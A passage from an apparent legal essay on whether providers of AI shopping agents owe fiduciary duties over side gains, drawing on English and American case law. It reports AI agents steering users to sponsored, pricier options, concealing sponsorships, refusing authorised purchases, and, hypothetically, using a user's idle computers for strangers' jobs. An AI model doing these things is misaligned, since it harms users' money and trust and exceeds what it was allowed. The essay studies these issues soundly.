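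Langbein's defence would distinguish between the test cases, which the strict rule doesn't. It would fail in cases 1 and 3 because the agent paid $25 more than it needed to. It might succeed in case 2, since the agent bought the best item at the best price, but Langbein would also expect the provider to have disclosed the commission beforehand. The provider would probably lose case 4, although this is less obvious. Running strangers' jobs on the user's idle computers did no harm, but it did nothing for the user either, so it is hard to describe as serving the user's best interest.

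### Sparing the principal a hunt for proof

In *Parker v McKenna* (1874), Lord Justice James refused to consider whether an agent's dealings had hurt the principal. He said "the safety of mankind" required that no agent should be able to expose a principal to the danger of such an inquiry, though a judge in 1972 admitted that this might sound exaggerated.

The strict rule has a practical justification. A fiduciary knows why he made a decision and usually holds most of the records. A principal who had to prove disloyalty or loss would therefore lose some cases he ought to win and not bring others. The rule removes most of this disadvantage because the principal has to prove only that the fiduciary profited from his position.

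Langbein thinks this argument was once sound but is now out of date. The English Court of Chancery settled the strict rule in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when it was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses answered written questions instead of testifying at a trial. Lawyers had to draft the questions before hearing any of the answers and could put them to each witness only once. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge. Lord Eldon, who held that office, said in 1803 that in most of these cases "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth".

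Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after the Dickens novel about an endless Chancery case. He argues that modern courts can order people to hand over documents and have lawyers cross-examine them, and that professional trustees have to keep detailed records. He also finds it illogical that, under the old reasoning, courts refuse to look at the merits even when a trustee has hidden nothing, because some trustees might hide what they have done.

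Langbein admits that records won't reveal every irregularity and that amateur trustees keep worse records. But he also relies on reputation. The lawyers who draw up trusts deal with the same banks repeatedly, so a bank that treats beneficiaries badly risks losing those lawyers' recommendations. According to Langbein, Leslie (2005) trusts this safeguard less because she fears that the lawyers would rather stay on good terms with banks that might send them business.

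Leslie has since been similarly strict about charities, arguing that the law should presume against deals between a charity and its own directors. A review on the law site Jotwell supports her, and explains that business directors face looser rules because shareholders can monitor them and markets can correct their mistakes. A charity has no shareholders to do that monitoring. The user of an AI agent can change provider more easily than a beneficiary can change trustee, but a side gain gives the user a reason to switch only if they learn about it.

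*Regal* shows why the proof argument still matters. Regal's lawyers never based their case on the directors' conflict of interest over the split of the sale price. Regal won anyway, because it only had to show that the directors had profited from their position. Nolan concludes that the conflict rule needs the profit rule to support it.

Nolan's findings also weaken Lord Leggatt's observation that the directors' purchase aligned their interests with Regal's. He reasoned that both would gain if the subsidiary did well. That is true, but their interests still differed over the split, which a judge looking only at the purchase could easily have missed.

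However, the proof argument doesn't fully justify a rule without a defence. If the trouble is that the fiduciary holds the evidence, a court could put the burden of proof on the fiduciary, as Langbein proposes. A trustee with poor records would then lose. The argument supports going further only if disloyal fiduciaries would often produce convincing evidence anyway, or if the hearings would cost more than they were worth. Lord Briggs worried about the expense of such lawsuits. But he said that forensic difficulty had nothing to do with equity's refusal to ask what profit a fiduciary would have made without a breach, since courts had been answering such hypothetical questions for over 140 years.

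The case for the strict rule is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of proving motive. Records might show which sofas a buyer's agent looked at, but not whether the agent would have looked harder without a commission. Conaglen has argued that fiduciary rules exist to help ensure that fiduciaries perform their other duties, such as the duty to search competently. On his account, the law removes a motive for doing the job badly because bad work can be hard to recognise.

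### The fruit of the principal's property

Deterrence and proof are reasons for taking money from a fiduciary, but they don't show that the principal has a right to it, since the state could collect it instead. One practical reason to give it to the principal is that principals would rarely sue if they couldn't keep the proceeds. Havelock's *Account of Profits and Mixed Funds* describes the principal's occasional windfall as something courts tolerate to keep equity's standards strict. That doesn't explain why the principal deserves the windfall.

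In a well-known 1968 article on *Boardman*, Gareth Jones argued that a principal should have no claim to an unauthorised profit unless the fiduciary had made it at the principal's expense. The law of unjust enrichment works this way. Someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake has to return it because the money came from the sender. Boardman's profit did not come from the trust, which could not have bought the shares anyway. Lord Briggs answered briefly that nobody in *Rukhadze* had claimed that the duty rested on unjust enrichment, but the duty still needs some basis.

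One possible reason is that profits made with someone's property belong to that person. Suppose you ask a neighbour to look after your house while you are away, and he rents it out for a week, cleans it and keeps the money. You have lost nothing, but most people would say that the rent is yours. In 1834 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Brougham, compared profits made with trust property to fruit, which belongs to the owner of the tree. In *Shallcross v Oldham*, the case of the shipmaster who carried his own coal, the judge likewise held that when an owner entrusts a thing to an agent to use for the owner's benefit, all the profits from using it belong to the owner.

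Lord Leggatt gave the most careful version of this argument in *Rukhadze*. A principal has a right that the fiduciary will not interfere with the principal's own use of the property. If the fiduciary violates that right and causes a loss, compensation remedies it. The principal also has a right that the fiduciary will use the property only for the principal's benefit. Violating this second right may cause no loss, so compensation would often be zero. A court can't undo the use, but it can treat the proceeds as if the fiduciary had earned them for the principal. This reasoning doesn't depend on the fiduciary being dishonest or on deterring anyone.

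Courts can also order the same remedy against defendants who aren't fiduciaries, such as a business that infringes a patent or copyright. Ownership also explains why the duty continues after the job ends. A director who has resigned no longer makes decisions for the company, so he can't have a conflict of interest in making them, but resigning gives him no new right to use its confidential plans.

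The argument is weaker when the "property" is information or an opportunity. The judges in *Boardman* disagreed about whether information could be property. Lord Leggatt thought they were mostly using the word in different senses. He said the important question is which of the two people has the right to decide how to use the information.

This argument risks being circular. The opportunity belongs to the principal because the fiduciary may not exploit it, and the fiduciary may not exploit it because it belongs to the principal. To avoid this, a court needs an independent way to tell whose opportunity it is. Lord Leggatt said the opportunity must at least have come to the fiduciary through the job. He thought a court might also require that the knowledge was not public and that the principal's efforts or assets had produced the opportunity, but he left the question for another case.

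Ownership clearly explains why the user should get the $30 in case 4, because the money came from using the user's computers for something other than the user's project. The commissions in cases 1 to 3 are harder to explain this way, because the money came from the seller and the user never had a right to it. Lord Leggatt said that the hotel manager who took a secret commission in *Murad* had exploited an opportunity that came to him through his role. By the same reasoning, the $15 in case 2 would belong to the user because the seller paid it to get the user's business.

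That stretches the idea of property a long way. Price-comparison websites also earn fees from sellers for bringing them customers, and few people think those fees belong to the customers. The difference, if there is one, must be that the website never agreed to act for the customers alone. So for commissions, the ownership argument seems to depend partly on the agent's promise to act only for the user.

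### An undertaking of loyalty

Lord Briggs held that anyone who takes on a fiduciary role undertakes single-minded loyalty, and that a duty to hand over profits comes with it. A court that orders payment makes the fiduciary perform this duty, much as it would make a borrower repay a debt. A lender doesn't have to prove that late payment caused a loss or that the borrower was dishonest. If the dealer's $500 is like a debt, the school doesn't have to prove that it was harmed either.

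Lord Burrows preferred to treat the order as a remedy for the wrong of making an unauthorised profit from a fiduciary position. Most wrongs lead only to compensation, so he gave two reasons for taking the fiduciary's gain. The first was that a cynical wrongdoer should not profit from breaking a duty, but he accepted that this can't explain cases where the fiduciary was honest. The second was that loyalty requires a sacrifice of self-interest, so letting a fiduciary keep the profit would contradict the duty.

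Lord Leggatt also saw the order as a remedy, and he had a practical objection to Lord Briggs's view. Unlike a borrower, the defendants in *Rukhadze* could not have known how much they owed, because it took a second trial to calculate their profit and the size of their allowance was up to the judge. Lord Leggatt said that nobody had ever suggested they had a duty to pay over everything when they received it and then ask for some of it back.

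His argument seems stronger when the profit is uncertain. It has less force against a plain commission, where everyone can see the amount. The choice between the theories could also affect how a provider has to behave. If Lord Briggs is right, a provider that owed fiduciary duties in case 2 would have to pay the user the $15 without being asked, whereas on Lord Leggatt's view it could wait for the user to claim it. Both would allow the claim. Lord Briggs also agreed with Lord Burrows that the defendants in *Rukhadze* would lose even if the order were only a remedy.

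Neither version settles what the fiduciary promised. Accepting a harmless commission breaks a promise to take nothing from the role except agreed pay, but it doesn't obviously break a promise to serve another person's best interests. Much of the dispute between Langbein and the defenders of the strict rule is about which promise the law should read into the relationship. In American trust law, the strict rule applies unless the person who creates the trust relaxes it in the trust's terms. Where nobody has discussed the matter, a court has to decide what the fiduciary agreed to.

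Some fiduciaries don't realise that they have promised anything. In *Rukhadze*, Lady Rose described how the men set up their companies and contracts largely for tax and regulatory reasons. Rukhadze himself dismissed the entities in an email as "meaningless structures". Lady Rose accepted that chance could determine whether arrangements like these created fiduciary duties, and that one member of the group was now using those duties to claim everything.

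Even so, she would not relax the rule. She thought it would be very hard to define which companies' directors should benefit from a softer version, and that people who use corporate structures for their own convenience must also accept the burdens. Lord Briggs thought the answer to ignorance of the law was better education. For both, a person gave the undertaking by accepting the role, whether or not they understood what it involved. This makes the law workable but weakens the argument's moral appeal, because it is harder to accuse people of breaking their word when they didn't know they had given it.

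### What must be true of the person bound

These arguments depend on different facts about whoever has to pay. Deterrence works only on someone who responds to incentives. A provider that negotiates commissions clearly does, but whether an AI agent does is a separate question. Even a provider is deterred only by the threat of losing profits it hoped to make. In case 4, nobody at the provider expected the $30, so the prospect of handing it over would give the provider little reason to spend money on supervising its agents.

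The proof argument applies to anyone who controls the evidence, and it gets weaker as the principal's own access to the records improves.

A claim based on ownership requires only that the gain came from something entrusted for the principal's use. What the holder wanted, knew or intended doesn't matter, nor does whether the holder could have been deterred. Ownership is therefore the most promising basis for claiming the $30, though perhaps not for claiming the commissions.

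The promise theory applies only if someone has undertaken to act for the principal, which courts may infer from that person's role. A provider that has only sold the user software has given no such undertaking, so on this theory it can keep its commissions.

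## When an AI agent acts for a user, who owes the duty, if anyone does?

A court can take away a profit only from someone it can order to pay. When an AI agent buys a sofa for a user, the duty could fall on the agent itself, its developer or its deployer. The developer and deployer are often the same company.

The AI agent is the easiest to rule out, because software has no legal personality and so can't make a contract, own money or be a defendant. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that nobody could enforce a duty placed on the software, which would have no assets to pay a judgment. The threat of a judgment wouldn't improve its behaviour either. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, observe that human agents stay loyal partly to protect their income, reputation and freedom, none of which an AI agent has to lose.

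Legislatures could give software legal personality, as they gave it to companies. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose this because companies would use it to limit their own liability. Air Canada has already argued that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

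If an AI agent were a legal person, it would also be in the position of Gulliver, the chairman in *Regal* who owed nothing because other people had received the profit. The user could then sue the provider only as an accomplice, and under English law an accomplice to this kind of breach is liable only if it was dishonest. If the software is instead the provider's tool, the same company acts for the user and receives the $40.

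### Does the user control the agent?

The remaining candidates for the duty are the companies that develop or deploy the agent. In American law, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find this relationship between a user and one of these companies, because the user doesn't directly control what the company does. They want Congress to create the duty by statute.

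Cheong and colleagues explain that control over an AI system can be divided among several companies. One trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third may build it into an application with its own instructions and tools. The user who types a request can't see or change most of what shapes the response, and has no contract with most of these companies. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, so Cheong and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fit this arrangement.

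An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, uses examples to test whether AI agents fit the legal definition of an agent. Someone who asks ChatGPT to research cheap flights creates no agency, because the software does nothing that affects a third party. Someone who tells an airline's own AI agent to book a seat for less than $300 is at best the airline's customer, on the other side of the deal. The last example is LitAI, an invented literary agency whose AI agents pitch first novels to hundreds of publishers. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI itself to be the novelist's legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. The software can't even be LitAI's subagent, since a subagent must be personally liable to the novelist and must put the novelist's interests ahead of LitAI's. So even the sceptics leave room for a deployer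 to owe the duty.

The argument from control also seems to prove too much. The Restatement's commentary, which Desai and Riedl quote, describes the principal's right of control as the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A client can do all of this without knowing what a solicitor is thinking or how the firm calculates bonuses. A user who sets a spending limit, inspects an order and can cancel the service has much the same powers.

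Desai and Riedl raise a harder problem about whose instructions come first. OpenAI's February 2025 model specification ranked the deployer's instructions above the user's. In one of its examples, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to sell a competitor's product, and the assistant declines and offers the shop's own. Desai and Riedl infer that such an agent would legally be the deployer's agent, not the user's. That is surely right for a shop. But if a brokerage ordered its staff to favour the firm over its clients, it would still owe those clients a duty, and the order would breach it. Likewise, a deployer that has offered to act for the user should still owe the duty even if its agent puts the deployer's instructions first.

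Cheong and colleagues also argue that harm is hard to trace through so many companies, because few of them leave evidence of what they contributed. This is a serious obstacle to claims for compensation but less of one to an account of profits, where the user must show who received the money and in what role, but need not show whose training data or instructions produced the agent's choice.

Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a specification for engineers, a list of harms to avoid, rather than apply it directly to software. They argue that software design, by restricting access, already achieves much of what the law achieves by threatening human agents. An AI agent typically reaches a bank or shop through an interface whose owner decides which requests to accept, and a purchase needs authentication. But they find a gap in how companies train models. Companies usually aim for a model that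 is helpful, harmless and honest, and an agent can be all three while buying from the wrong seller. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to these aims, along with disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone.

Access controls are good at stopping an agent from exceeding its authority, but they don't prevent the paid steering in case 1, where the agent stays within the $500 limit and passes every login and payment check. Training the agent to be loyal might prevent the steering, but if it fails, the training gives the user no claim to the $40. Desai and Riedl want the companies behind AI agents to be responsible for them, but a court would still have to decide what a particular company owes.

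### A duty that arises from the sales pitch

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that courts can already decide who, if anyone, owes the duty, without new legislation. Common-law judges have long recognised fiduciary relationships in new settings by looking closely at the facts. For AI systems, Marks would have them look at how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how users rely on it. The deployer would owe a duty of loyalty that rules out kickbacks, but only within the scope of what the system undertook to do.

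Marks describes a range of cases, from a system that its deployer sells as a financial adviser to a chatbot to which users attribute an authority it never claimed. Marks also thinks that AI, unlike any earlier technology, can create the duty by itself. On this view, if a shopping agent tells a user that it is working only for them, that statement could help to bind the deployer, even if nobody at the company wrote it.

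Marks builds on a proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". The proposal never took hold in law. Marks argues this is because a social network or search engine has no defined task and its users don't delegate anything meaningful to it. An agent with a shopping list and a payment card does have a defined task, which its user has delegated to it.

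The theory is open to dispute on how much weight a user's trust should carry if the company never asked for it, and on Marks's view that deployers shouldn't be able to disclaim the duty in standard terms of service. The UK Supreme Court had in effect already addressed both points in an August 2025 ruling on car loans. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but it is the most detailed recent treatment of when an intermediary who earns commission becomes a fiduciary.

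### What the car dealers had not promised

Most people in Britain who buy a car do so on credit, often through the dealer. The dealer obtains an offer from a lender, which pays the dealer a commission. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered together the cases of three customers who had known little or nothing about these commissions.

 

A&O Shearman's *Commission not impossible* sets out what each of them bought.

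| Customer | Car | Price | Commission to the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcraft, a student nurse | Fiat 500 | £8,530 | About £200 |
| Wrench, a postman | Audi TT | £8,995 | Just under £200 |
| Wrench | BMW 3 series | £9,750 | £400 |
| Johnson, a factory supervisor | Suzuki Swift | £6,499 | £1,650.95 |

The customers sued the lenders, not the dealers. They argued that the dealers were fiduciaries and that the lenders had bribed them, or had dishonestly helped them make secret profits. The Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The Supreme Court reversed it on both bribery and fiduciary duty.

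Under the court's test, a fiduciary duty arises when someone consciously takes responsibility for another person's property or affairs, and knows or ought to realise that the other person will expect loyalty. The car dealers had not done this. They were selling cars, and arranging the finance was part of the sale, not a separate service. They had no authority to sign a loan agreement for the customer, and for some purposes the law treated them as the lender's agents. Some had offered to find a suitable loan, but the judges distinguished an offer to find the best deal from an offer to act altruistically. No reasonable onlooker would have thought the dealer was giving up its own interest in a profitable sale.

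The customers' trust in the dealers didn't make them fiduciaries. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Shifting Gears* (2025), the court regarded vulnerability as a consequence of a fiduciary relationship, not a cause of it. People trust plumbers to do a job properly and take waiters' advice about wine, but that doesn't make plumbers or waiters fiduciaries.

The ruling also confirmed that paying a secret commission to a fiduciary is a wrong in itself, for which the customer can sue the payer. Neither the payer's intention nor the payment's effect on the recipient's mind is relevant. But a payment counts as a bribe only if the recipient is a fiduciary, and none of the recipients were, so all the claims on this basis failed.

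Johnson still won, under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court reopen a credit agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The commission equalled 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total interest and fees. His documents described the dealer as choosing from a panel of lenders, but it had to give one lender, FirstRand, first refusal. He hadn't read them, but the judges doubted that a lender could expect a commercially unsophisticated customer to do so. They ordered FirstRand to pay him the whole commission with interest. An account of profits would have produced the same sum if the dealer had been a fiduciary.

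### A shop's assistant and an independent one

A shop that puts an AI assistant on its own website is in much the same position as the car dealers, because shoppers know that the shop wants to sell them something. The court compared the dealers to a sales assistant who tells a customer that a garment looks good. If the AI assistant favours the products with the highest margins, the shop probably doesn't have to account to the shopper for the extra profit, even if the assistant sounds friendly.

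Amazon's assistant is harder to classify because it also buys from other retailers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app and collect data on what they buy elsewhere, and that it doesn't tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. When the agent recommends Amazon's own products, Amazon looks like a dealer. When it places an order with another shop using the customer's payment details, it does something the car dealers had no power to do. A court could find that Amazon acts for the shopper only when it places orders with other shops.

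An independent assistant, from a company with no goods of its own to sell, is more like the energy broker Utilitywise in the Court of Appeal's *Expert Tooling and Automation Limited v Engie Power Limited* (2025). Expert Tooling, a manufacturer, authorised Utilitywise to deal with its electricity supply and paid it nothing. Utilitywise's website offered customers "a trusted advisor on your side" and promised to negotiate on their behalf. Utilitywise placed the business with Engie, which paid it a commission and added the cost to Expert Tooling's bills. Under the first contract, the commission was 5.6p of the daytime price of 17.82p per unit, and came to an estimated £112,000 over five years.

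Expert Tooling knew there was a commission but not its size. The trial judge called the relationship a "paradigm agency" and held that Utilitywise owed fiduciary duties, which nobody challenged on appeal. Expert Tooling lost in the lower courts for other reasons. After *Hopcraft*, both sides agreed that its appeal should succeed, and the UK Supreme Court's *Decision on allowing the appeal* records judgment in its favour. Wilberforce Chambers' *Supreme Court allows appeal in Expert Tooling and Automation Ltd v Engie* (2026) reports that the judgment covered the full secret commission. Engie had to pay it. Utilitywise had gone into administration in 2019 and no longer existed.

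The deployer of a shopping agent may be in a position much like the broker's in *Expert Tooling*. It may charge the user nothing, advertise that its agent works on the user's behalf, and take its income from sellers. It might argue that it owes no fiduciary duty because the user approves each purchase, as OpenAI's wallet requires. But the judge in *Expert Tooling* treated the broker as a fiduciary even though an employee of the customer signed the last two of the five contracts. The case has limited force as a precedent, because no higher court had to decide whether the broker was a fiduciary.

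*Hopcraft* supports the parts of Marks's theory that concern marketing and self-presentation, since both can show what a deployer has undertaken. A user's reliance matters much less under *Hopcraft*. Disclaimers also put users at greater risk than Marks would like, because English courts fit any fiduciary duty around the terms of the contract. If a deployer advertised loyalty but denied it in the small print, a court would have to decide which described the real bargain.

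### Promising loyalty by contract

The small print therefore matters. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a study for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of them accepted duties of loyalty, but none expressly denied an agency relationship with the user. They mostly warned users not to rely on the output for professional advice, offered the service without warranties and capped the company's liability. OpenAI's business terms went further, stating that the parties were independent contractors and not agents.

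Greenwood regards this as a commercial choice that companies could make differently. In the United States, a lawyer's confidential communications can lose their legal protection if an outsider sees them, unless the outsider is helping the lawyer as an agent. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, within limits, because they couldn't otherwise sell the product.

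He proposes something similar for AI agents in general. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could promise its own users specific, observable behaviour, whatever the model's developer has disclaimed. For example, it could promise that the agent will stay within the user's instructions and disclose any payment from a seller that influences a recommendation. A user could then sue for breach of contract without proving that the company was a fiduciary.

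Greenwood tested whether a model would keep such promises by writing them into the instructions of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and giving it 47 scenarios. A second model judged the answers. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In most of the failures, it was too cautious and refused a purchase or lease that the user had clearly authorised.

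Those results are weak evidence about side gains. Only two of the 40 consumer scenarios, and one of the business ones, presented a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but the test was easy. In the published example, the instructions stated that the model would earn a 3% commission on certain televisions, and the model had to disclose this and recommend a television on its merits. A deployer that wanted to hide a commission wouldn't tell its agent about it. In case 3 (untaught steering), the agent might not be able to report its own preference even if asked. Greenwood also tested a model's written answers, not a working agent with a payment card, and describes the results as a baseline for the method.

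The contract also has a legal weakness, because the usual remedy for breach is compensation, which would give the user nothing in case 2 (harmless commission). In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court held that a purely contractual promise of disinterested advice isn't enough to make a commission a bribe. A company that expressly promised loyalty might well become a fiduciary, but then the promise would matter as an undertaking as well as a contract term. The companies that earn the most from commissions also have the least reason to make such a promise.

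### More than one principal

At work, an agent usually serves an employer as well as the user. Suppose a company pays for an AI travel agent and instructs it to book the cheapest suitable flight. An employee asks it to book a trip to a conference. Two flights are suitable, one with a stop for $400 and a direct one for $460. The airline with the direct flight pays the deployer $20 for each booking. The agent books the direct flight, so the employee is delighted and the deployer receives $20, but the employer overpays by $60.

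The employee typed the request, but the employer engaged the deployer and paid the fare, so the employer has the better claim to the $20. The employee can't let the deployer keep it without the employer's authority. Regal's directors had a similar problem when they relied on their own board's permission.

The law can handle the conflict between the employee and the employer over which flight to book. Under the Restatement, an agent may serve several principals if all of them give informed consent. The Supreme Court noted in *Hopcraft* that a trustee may have to choose which members of a family to pay, and does the job properly by choosing disinterestedly. The travel agent could likewise follow the employer's policy and let the employee choose between flights at the same price. The deployer's interest in the $20 is different because the deployer makes the choice and can't be disinterested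 about its own income.

Cheong and colleagues are right that several parties shape what the agent does, but they acknowledge that the law divides similar chains of people into pairs. Here the $20 is a matter between the employer and the deployer. The approach works less well if the airline pays the model's developer instead, because the developer has promised the employer nothing and the deployer has received nothing to hand over.

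Another objection is that undivided loyalty to one person would be dangerous. Cheong and colleagues warn of an "AI henchman" that ignores its provider's safety rules to serve the user. But human agents don't have to follow unlawful instructions, and a provider that refuses to help with a crime doesn't profit on the side by refusing. The profit rule would let the provider keep its safety rules and make it hand over only its commissions.

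### Who could be sued today

According to Greenwood, the law is unsettled on whether AI agents owe fiduciary duties, so any answer is a prediction. The answer depends mainly on what the deployer offered to do.

In case 1 (paid steering), the user's best claim is against the deployer of an independent assistant that the deployer advertised as acting for the user. Under English law the user could seek the $40. The user could also claim against the seller if it knew that the assistant was acting for the user, and a payment for steering the choice would be good evidence that it knew. The user could recover the $40 only once. An American user could rely on the Restatement's rule against benefits from third parties if a court accepted the deployer as an agent. Marks would accept it as one, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that it is. If the assistant was the shop's own, the user would probably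 need to show that it made a false statement, such as a claim that $450 was the lowest price, and could then expect to recover the $25 loss.

Johnson's route would rarely help, because it applies only to credit agreements. American regulators have broader powers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosure of payments that might affect the credibility of an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should cover AI agents in theory, but it isn't clear how the commission will enforce them.

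Case 2 (harmless commission) depends on whether the deployer is a fiduciary. If it is, the user can claim the $15 from the deployer, or from a seller that knew whom the assistant was acting for. Otherwise, because the user has lost nothing, they will probably recover nothing unless the deployer falsely claimed to take no commissions.

The deployer is again the natural defendant in case 3 (untaught steering). Under *Hopcraft*, a fiduciary must have consciously taken on responsibility, but a deployer does that by offering to shop for people, whether or not it knows about the preference its agent acquired in training. The user could therefore claim the $40 on the same basis as in case 1. A claim for carelessness would be worth only $25 and might be harder to win. Cheong and colleagues point out that no profession or licensing system has established what a competent AI agent does, so a court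 would have no settled standard to apply.

In case 4 (idle computers), the user's position depends on whose name is on the account. If the agent opened it with the user's identity, the user may already control the $30 and have no need to sue. If the account belongs to the provider, and the provider had undertaken to act for the user, the user could claim the money from it, much as the shipowner did in *Shallcross v Oldham*. If the agent opened it under an invented name, the provider has received nothing and the software can't be a defendant. The user would then have to persuade whoever runs the account to release the money.

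## What side gains have AI agents been seen to make?

OpenAI has openly charged shops for sales made through ChatGPT, and experiments show that most AI models will steer users toward a sponsor if their instructions suggest it. There is much less evidence of agents making gains that nobody told them to make. The best-known example comes from an agent in training, and its developers did not say whether it earned anything.

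### Commissions in the open

OpenAI's first checkout service for ChatGPT came close to case 2 (harmless commission). From September 2025, users could buy some of the products that ChatGPT suggested without leaving the chat, and the merchant paid OpenAI a fee. OpenAI said at the launch that the fee did not affect its product results, which it ranked "purely on relevance to the user" (Fortune, 2025). According to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*, merchants on Shopify's e-commerce platform were to pay 4% of each sale from 26 January 2026. Amazon typically takes 15%. On the $425 item in case 2, a 4% fee would be $17.

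The Keyword reported that OpenAI had ended the service and would let merchants use their own checkouts. The fee was public while it existed, so it was not a secret commission. But a shopper might have known about the fee without knowing the amount, like the manufacturer in *Expert Tooling*.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a fee like this affects what a chatbot recommends. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it worded the recommendation as a personal preference ("my pick") 79% of the time, yet the products often changed when the question was repeated. The researchers also sent the questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini models through their APIs, the connections that software developers use. On average,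 ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of the web sources they displayed. The researchers did not test whether payments influenced the answers, but their results suggest that a study testing this through an API may not show how the product that shoppers use behaves.

### Agents told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company's income conflicts with a user's interests. They had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking website. In each trial, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model chose between two flights with similar schedules. One cost between $500 and $699, and the other, on an airline that sponsored the website, cost between $1,200 and $1,500.

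In the system prompt, the researchers asked the model to favour sponsors but did not require it. One version included the instruction "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

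Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers in well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and to 49% of less privileged customers, such as warehouse workers.

Wu and colleagues argue that their prompt left models free to choose whether to favour sponsors, so a model's response shows how it weighs the sponsor's interests against the user's by default. The responses of the 23 models varied widely even though all received the same kind of request, which supports the view that they were not simply following an instruction to favour sponsors.

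The researchers also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though not always as rarely as the instruction called for. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A provider that promises loyalty therefore can't rely on writing the promise into its agent's instructions.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out prices in a way that avoided an unfavourable comparison 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of the lowest rates of recommending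 sponsors in the first experiment, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of these replies.

In a third experiment, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which were likely to harm a user who was short of money. The models were prompted to promote the lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested them, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

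None of this produced a side gain, because no customer bought a ticket and no airline paid a commission. The prompts presented the model as a booking website's assistant, and a customer might expect such a website to promote its partners. Legally, an assistant in that role is closer to the car dealers in *Hopcraft* than to an independent assistant that has promised to work for the user.

The fares show that a side gain can be much smaller than the loss it causes. A customer who took the sponsored flight would have overpaid by at least $501. In some trials the researchers told the model that the website earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, and the largest possible commission, 20% of the most expensive ticket, is $300. Compensation would therefore be worth more to the customer than an account of profits, the reverse of case 1 (paid steering).

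### Asking for a table

A user may be able to prevent this kind of steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Without any countermeasure, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81%.

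The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message for the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table before picking the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models.

The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model how to choose. Another version of the request told it to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and didn't mention a table. That instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4% on the open-weight models and 6.5% on the OpenAI ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the agent a clear rule about price.

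Such a rule would help the user in case 1, who is choosing between identical items, if the agent considers both sellers. It would be less useful to someone buying a sofa, who wants the agent's judgement about quality as well as price. The models in these tests received a complete list of two flights, but if an agent searches for the options itself and leaves out the cheaper seller, the user can't tell from a table of what it found.

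Maier and colleagues also tested whether a bigger commission leads to more steering. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model was following a request to favour sponsors, and it took far more account of what the customer could afford than of what the website would earn.

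Both studies used a second AI model to grade the replies, for example on whether they disclosed the sponsorship, and the exact percentages depend on that grading. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies. The share graded as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The grades for disclosure differed even more. Among replies to customers who had asked for another airline, the share graded as concealing a sponsorship was 33% with GPT-4o and only 5% with an open-weight model. The 65% average that Wu and colleagues report for concealment is therefore a rough figure. The fall to nearly zero is more reliable, because it appeared with all three graders.

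### What steering does to people's choices

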